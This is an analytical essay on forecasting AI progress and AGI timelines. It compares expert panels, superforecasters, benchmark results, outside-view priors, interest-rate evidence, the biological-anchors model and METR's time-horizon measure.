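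Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. Tetlock's political experts had lost to similar rules twenty years earlier. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI questions, where scores rose steeply, so its overall success is no reason to use it for AI.

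The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who worry about AI catastrophe nor people who don't can therefore claim the better forecasting record. The test was weak, because 38 short-run questions may reveal little about judgment over a century. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

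### A standing panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of 339 experts. Of these, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part.

Tetlock and Karger found that forecasts differed little between types of expert but widely between individuals. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The panel's median forecast may therefore be one that few members hold.

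The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The first version of the paper reported these predicted vote shares as probabilities, including a prominent early result that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the error in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025).

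Numbers like titotal's show the problem. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The institute's scoring rule penalises squared errors, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

On the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% thinks rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. If she expects just 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, her answer implies a 16% chance. It implies a 23% chance only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

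This can't fix the published figure, because nobody knows how many people answered the question as written. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute corrected the paper's wording, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the format, arguing that they can count votes in 2030 but could never score an opinion about whether progress was rapid. They also noted that each of the paper's five main findings had other support. Both points are fair, but no other question came as close to what most readers want to know.

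Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that load and unload dishwashers, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress. One of the paper's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

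### AGI dates and a forecast nearly met in weeks

In the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the probability of AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

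The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it arrives this century, and they give a 20% chance that it doesn't. A person who held the median answers would therefore give AGI a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance by 2050. She would reach even odds only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. That would be in the late 2050s, about halfway between the dates for 50% and 75%.

The same survey included a much shorter-term forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon on software tasks at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result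 of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Panel members who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 gave higher ratings, on average, the second time. On a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters were the more sceptical group in 2022, but they now expect both AGI and eight-hour time horizons slightly sooner than the experts do.

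### Scoring 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders were almost the only people who had been too optimistic.

The panel's own publications support him on mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of problems like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days solving. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd himself had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, a score that AI had already passed by the end of 2025.

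AI also exceeded experts' forecasts on a programming test. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* records that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. But the 33% came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous leading models had together solved three, so the advance was smaller than "five years of progress in a few weeks" suggests.

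Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's verdict on company leaders should be treated with more caution. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener who allowed six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Allowing up to three times the stated wait would turn a three-year forecast into a range of three to nine years. Most of the leaders' boldest claims also can't be judged yet, because they predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Tetlock and Karger's summary. One that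 can be judged was wrong, Elon Musk's claim in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

Forecasts of small effects on the wider economy have held up. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. By October 2026 there had been no large effect on GDP or employment. Forecasters deserve some credit for this, though simply predicting no change would have been as accurate.

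Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after he knew the results, which could exaggerate the pattern. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, avoided that problem by setting its survey questions in advance. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

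| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
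| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These enthusiasts were roughly right about benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who came third in the survey and now works at METR, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated most of the benchmarks and predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. The revenue error arose partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

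Not all forecasters underestimated progress. The underestimates were largest among those who expected it to be slow, and one group that expected fast progress predicted benchmark results well for a year.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

The most common error seems to have been expecting a fast recent trend to slow down again. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra did something similar in January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she forecast 24 in case the trend had sped up. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though this was very rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra nonetheless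 called her software forecasts much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Differences in growth rate compound quickly. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. After two years, a time horizon of one hour becomes 9 hours at the old rate and 100 hours at the new one. A forecaster who splits the difference, at about 5.5-fold a year, predicts 30 hours, which is less than a third of the actual figure if the new trend continues. Expecting some slowdown was still reasonable, because a short run of unusually fast progress could easily be a blip, and the same analysis predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

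Todd also thinks he misread percentage scores by treating every percentage point as the same amount of progress. He later decided that a rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Since no score can exceed 100%, a more careful version of this idea assumes that the odds of solving a problem, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by the same factor each year.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores can depend heavily on the choice of scale. The best score rose from 2% in early December 2024 to 40.7% a year later. If it gained the same number of percentage points again, it would reach 79% by the end of 2026. If the odds instead grew by the same factor again, about 34, it would reach 96%, much closer to the 94% that AI had reached by September. However, OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model later in December 2024. Starting from that score, the two methods give 57% and 60%. These are close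 to each other and both far too low, so the choice of scale can explain only part of the error.

Superforecasters may also have relied on a habit of caution about dramatic outcomes. They earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where such outcomes usually don't happen by the deadline. One superforecaster showed this caution in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He expected self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He assumed that the share would roughly double each year, and he worried that an accident and a regulatory backlash could delay growth by a year. His forecast for 2030 was 17.3%, close to the experts' 20%.

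Nobody has tested whether such caution caused the superforecasters' low odds on AI in 2022. That explanation would fit the tournament's results. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, and they were closer to the truth on climate.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

On FrontierMath, AI passed the panel's forecast for 2030 within little more than a year, at least four times as fast as the experts expected. Dividing the 24 years between 2026 and the panel's AGI date of 2050 by the same factor of four would move AGI to 2032. This calculation assumes that the remaining obstacles to AGI will be overcome as quickly as mathematics problems with checkable answers were, and forecasters disagree about that assumption.

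Some people expect AGI to arrive late because they expect AI to improve slowly on tests. Others expect fast improvement on tests but think test results are weak evidence of ability to do real work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running in parallel. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

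The same trend can make an early date seem less likely and a later one more likely. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the probability that AI will fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite possible. It also describes a reasonable case that steady growth in time horizons makes automation by 2033 more likely, but concludes that this does not outweigh the reasons to think it less likely.

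How much the errors in benchmark forecasts should change someone's AGI timeline therefore depends on the reasons behind it. Someone who expected AGI late because they thought AI would still be struggling with FrontierMath in 2030 should now expect it sooner. Someone who doubts that test scores carry over to ordinary jobs has less reason to change their forecast, and can point to AI's small effects on GDP and employment. Revenue is the hardest evidence for that person to explain, because customers presumably pay for AI that is useful to them, and they have paid far more than even enthusiasts expected.

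## What does the outside view say about when transformative AI arrives?

A forecaster who doubts that test scores carry over to real work can set AI's abilities aside and ask how long similar things have taken. Kahneman's team could compare itself with other curriculum teams, but AI has no obvious reference class, and different choices lead to very different answers. This is known as the *reference class problem*.

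### Which past cases resemble AI?

Sceptics often group forecasts of imminent AGI with earlier forecasts about AI. They argue that Simon and Minsky were confident and wrong, so the next confident forecaster probably will be too. That is a fair reason to distrust forecasters, but it doesn't imply a date for AGI. The record is also bound to be one-sided, because no forecast of AGI's arrival can come true until AGI exists.

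AGI also belongs to the class of ambitious goals that scientific fields have set themselves. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists eleven such goals that researchers achieved, with a median time of 75 years. AI became a field at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, so 75 years would end in 2031. But the list includes only goals that were achieved, just as Fox's seven to ten years covered only the teams that finished, so 2031 is too early for a median estimate.

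People who compare AI to electricity or the internet are placing it in the class of *general-purpose technologies*, which find uses across most of the economy. These technologies usually took decades to change how people worked, so the comparison suggests that AI's effects will be slow, even if the inventions themselves come quickly.

The smallest reference class contains the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which transformative AI would by definition resemble. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, studied how many times the world economy doubled between such changes in its growth. A later model used his work to estimate when the next change would come. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, with figures from about 2022, this model gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 21% chance by 2100. These probabilities depend on how common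 the modeller assumes very long waits are, and a handful of past changes provides little evidence about that. The modeller must also assume that AI will cause the next change.

Yudkowsky has called disputes of this kind "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps arguing for the class it prefers. He suspects that people first pick a class by intuition, because some past case looks similar, and then present the class as their reason. He would rather study the causes at work in the case at hand, and he does not expect past cases to be a guide once those causes have changed enough. In the same online discussion, another participant guessed that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view people can realistically manage, because it sets limits that nearly always contain the truth. Hanson was also sceptical of Yudkowsky's alternative, but he wanted data.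 He suggested listing past topics, what each style of reasoning had predicted and who turned out to be right, and he noted that this would be an outside view of the dispute itself.

Even without such a list, a forecaster can use several reference classes and publish what each one implies, which makes it harder to pick a class for the answer it gives. Davidson's report is the most thorough attempt to do this for AGI.

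### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and learns only two things each year: the size of the research effort and that AGI does not exist yet. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses a *first-trial probability*, *p*, the chance she would have given, before any trials, to success in the first year. Each failure lowers her estimate a little. In the simplest version of the model, after *T* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/*p* + *T*).

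Laplace's rule sets *p* at 1/2. By 2026 there had been 70 failed years, so the chance of success in the next one is 1/72 and the chance of failure is 71/72. The chance of failing for ten more years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 71/81, which leaves about a 12% chance of AGI by 2036. In general:

chance of no AGI in the next *n* years = (1/*p* + *T* − 1) / (1/*p* + *T* + *n* − 1)

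With *p* at 1/300, this is 369/379, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only about 2.6%.

Davidson rejects 1/2 because someone who started from that value in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and people knew this at the time. The rule also depends on an arbitrary unit. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. Davidson avoids this by estimating the chance of success over a long period, such as a century, and then choosing the *p* that fits.

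The table applies the formula to several values of *p*. The figures from 2020 match Davidson's own.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2026, as of 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 59% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 41% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

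Past failures to build AGI lower the forecast less than people tend to assume. If *p* is 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is lower in 2026 than it was in 2020 mostly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. In this model, past failures alone can't justify the view that AGI by 2036 is very unlikely. Someone who holds that view must also have expected from the start that AGI would take centuries.

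Davidson uses four reference classes to choose *p*, and he calls all the arguments from them weak. He puts most trust in the class of ambitious research goals. If such a goal has a 25% chance of success within a century, *p* is about 1/300, and if it has a 50% chance within 50 years, *p* is about 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society are rarer. Assuming that history contains two of them, *p* should be below about 1/130. To check that the method would not predict too many other breakthroughs, he supposes that researchers in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. He doubts that even one will arrive within a decade, which suggests a *p* below 1/100.

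The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. Davidson considers this class the least informative, because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. The rate also reflects the work of human mathematicians, and AI has presumably raised it since. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for *p*, with a central value of 1/300.

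### Counting researchers and computing power

Far more AI research took place in 2020 than in 1960, so it seems odd to count the two years equally. Davidson's second version of the model defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He assumes that research effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. AI therefore went through more trials each year than a typical field, which raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

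A third version counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI model as a trial, so a tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. GPT-3, the largest model in 2020, had cost about $4.6 million to train. If spending on the largest model rose to $100 million by 2036, there would be about 770 trials over that period, and if it rose to $100 billion there would be about 1,470. Starting from the same 1/300 per year, and using one of his middle assumptions about how much computing matters compared with research, he gets a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with $100 million of spending and 13% with $100 billion. His central estimate for this version is higher, at 15%, mainly because he gives half the weight to a much later starting point for counting failures.

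The $100 million case was meant to be conservative, but it proved far too cautious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train.

Choosing an earlier starting point can also lower the estimate. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since society began, so one could count failures from 5000 BC. With *p* at 1/50, that would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 0.23%. But technology hardly changed in most of those years. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to only about 140 trials. With *p* at 1/300, including those trials lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.1%.

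His overall forecast combines all three ways of counting and a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible. He chose the weights by intuition, then reduced the weight of any version under which the failures up to 2020 were surprising. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give from 1% to 18% for 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a LessWrong walk-through of the model, called the model useless, arguing that building AGI has no clear "first trial" and that there is no reason the odds of success in such a trial should help predict the odds in later ones. Davidson agrees that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He regards the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over the amount of effort that AGI might need. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps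 in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

A more serious problem is that the model's person in isolation never learns what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today it may well make them too low. In the version of the model that counts years, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell between 2020 and 2026, while Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates. Even if AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the person in isolation would not know. Davidson intended his figures as a starting point for people to adjust with such evidence, so anyone who quotes them today as a finished forecast ignores most of what has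 been learned since.

The same caution applies to other outside-view models. The three in Epoch AI's review all have a median date after 2100, and they give a 15%, 20% and 21% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2100. None of them uses measurements of AI's current abilities. If those measurements are informative, all three omit the same relevant evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

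### Technologies that spread slowly

The general-purpose-technology argument concerns what happens after the inventions. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Their use of "normal" includes technologies that transform society, as both of those did. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being.

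The standard example of slow adoption is the electric motor. American factories could buy electricity from the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the need to redesign factories. Factory owners gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building around the flow of work.

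Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the same reasoning to much more capable AI. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of social change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations can change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They see this as a reason to ask whether testing could become faster, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

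They are also cautious about AI's ability to do open-ended work. AI has improved rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the results.

These essays and Davidson's report are mostly about different events. Davidson estimates when AGI will exist, while Kapoor and colleagues ask how long capable AI takes to change society. AGI could arrive in 2032 and the economy could still take until the 2050s to reorganise around it. A forecaster who defines transformative AI by its effects should therefore expect it later than one who defines it by abilities, even if they agree about everything else. AI's small effect on GDP so far fits the comparison with electricity. The $100 billion in annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic fits less easily,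 although a company can buy AI long before it reorganises its work.

To work as an outside view, the argument needs more cases than electricity and the internet. A base rate would require a list of general-purpose technologies with the delay for each. Even a good list might mislead, because AI may be able to do much of the work of its own adoption, such as rewriting a company's software and retraining its staff, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign the factory. Past delays will be a much better guide if they come mainly from regulation, safety testing and people's reluctance to change.

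### What interest rates show

Another argument is based on how investors behave. People often use it as they would an outside view, to check their own reasoning about AI, but it is not strictly one, because it relies on other people's forecasts instead of a count of past cases.

In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, *real interest rates*, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save. People who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason too. In either case, borrowers must offer more to persuade anyone to lend. A standard formula for the real interest rate *r* is:

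*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* measures people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, *r* is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, *r* is 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, *r* is 8%.

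In early 2023, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are better evidence against confident forecasts of early AI than against a modest chance of it. Suppose, with the same *ρ* and *γ*, that growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 10% after ten years. If investors are sure it will stay at 2%, a 30-year bond yields 3% after inflation, and if they are sure of the jump, it yields 8.3%. If they give the jump a 10% chance, the yield is only 3.3%, and at even odds it is 4.7%. The yield stays low because investors value the bond mainly for the futures in which they are relatively poor and need the money, so the rich futures have little effect on its price. Bond yields are therefore very little help to a planner who wants to know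 whether the chance of a boom is 2% or 10%.

The link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" can mean more of the goods people already have or new kinds of goods. If AI made it possible to buy extra decades of healthy life, for example, money might be worth more in that future than it is now. People would then save for it, which would push interest rates down.

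Past data give some support to the link between expected growth and real interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that Chow and colleagues found higher medium-term real rates in countries where people expected faster growth and where faster growth followed. Earlier studies, which often used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. Comparing ordinary growth rates also can't show what would happen to real rates if people expected growth several times faster than normal.

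Real interest rates are no longer low. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds had passed 3%, according to *AI Infrastructure Bonds Push Up Real Yields* (2026), a Chinese article on the finance site JRJ. Anyone who bet in January 2023 that long-term real rates would rise was right about the direction.

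They may still be wrong about the cause. One strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom, as Yasmin (2026) reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*. But the supply of bonds has also grown. The JRJ article reports that large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. It also reports that the US government was heading for a deficit of about $1.9 trillion. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if investors expect nothing unusual for the economy as a whole.

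One way to separate these explanations is to look at how yields move when news about AI arrives. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If news about AI had caused the rise, the estimates should have gone up when major AI models were released, but over the three-day periods around those releases they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

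Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 releases by four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025, and also found that long-term yields fell. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect AGI sooner, whereas under the simple argument they should have risen. Under the standard model, the fall would mean that each release led investors to expect consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points a year lower, or an extreme outcome to be less likely.

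*Pricing Transformative AI*, the 2025 version of the study, explains that extinction and unlimited abundance have the same effect on bond prices, because a bond's payments are worthless to its owner in both. Bond yields therefore cannot show whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

Other explanations are compatible with optimism about growth. AI's profits may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe assets. Good news about AI may also make government debt safer, because faster growth would raise tax revenue. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* takes this view and argues that falling yields may be the normal result of investors becoming modestly more hopeful about growth. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If good news about growth can lower yields, the low rates of 2023 were weaker evidence for a late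 arrival than they first appeared, and the high rates of 2026 are equally weak evidence for an early one.

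## What do models built on specific evidence say about when it arrives?

Inside-view models start from measurements of AI itself, while outside-view models leave out what AI can currently do. A modeller estimates how fast a quantity such as the computing power used in training is growing, then works out when it will reach the level needed for transformative AI. Past growth is fairly easy to measure, but the required level is much harder to estimate because nobody has seen transformative AI. Forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore still disagree by years about the date.

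### Biological anchors

The most influential model of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time. Her 2020 report used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power transformative AI would need. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does.
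2. Estimate how much computing it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Lower that requirement each year to allow for *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computing.
4. Estimate how much computing a developer could afford each year, given falling prices, a growing economy and a rising share of spending on AI.
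5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

Nobody knew the answer to the second step, so Cotra made several rough comparisons, or "anchors", and took a weighted average. For some anchors, she assumed a network that does about as much computing as a brain, and varied whether it had to learn to plan over seconds or over years. Another anchor was the total computing done by the nervous systems of all animals during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

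Cotra defined transformative AI as AI able to raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her median estimate for its arrival was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The main error was in the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, and it was about 200%.

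Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. Reaching that level takes about 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. Most of the difference comes from the figure for algorithmic progress, since correcting that alone shortens the time to 13 years.

Cotra took the figure mainly from a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, equivalent to progress of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly towards a goal that nobody had reached. She acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." At the time, the blogger nostalgebraist warned that such a complicated model could depend on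 one or two inputs, and mentioned this one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that averaging guesses about something nobody understands does not make them reliable. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* supports him. Averaging works well when several methods measure the same thing and make different mistakes, as when charities estimate the effect of malaria nets in two ways. It does not help if the guesses are unrelated to the answer, and the computing done by worms has no obvious bearing on how hard AGI is to build. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one hardly changes the result.

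Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust the anchors, but the anchors were not the main cause of the error. If a modeller had used the growth rate that actually occurred, a tenfold error in the requirement would have moved the date by only about a year, and a thousandfold error by about three years.

Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method on different grounds, as useful for setting limits on the date. But Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. If AGI arrives around 2030, the limits will have been poor too. In an early review, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, identified the cause as the model's use of single values instead of ranges for key inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, which made its forecast overconfident.

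The median of 2050 has not yet been proved wrong, and it may be more accurate than it now appears, because growth of 20–30% a year is a much more demanding milestone than most that forecasters use today.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra had to compare AI with brains partly because nobody had a good scale for comparing AI's abilities with people's. METR's time horizon is such a scale for software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours.

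METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

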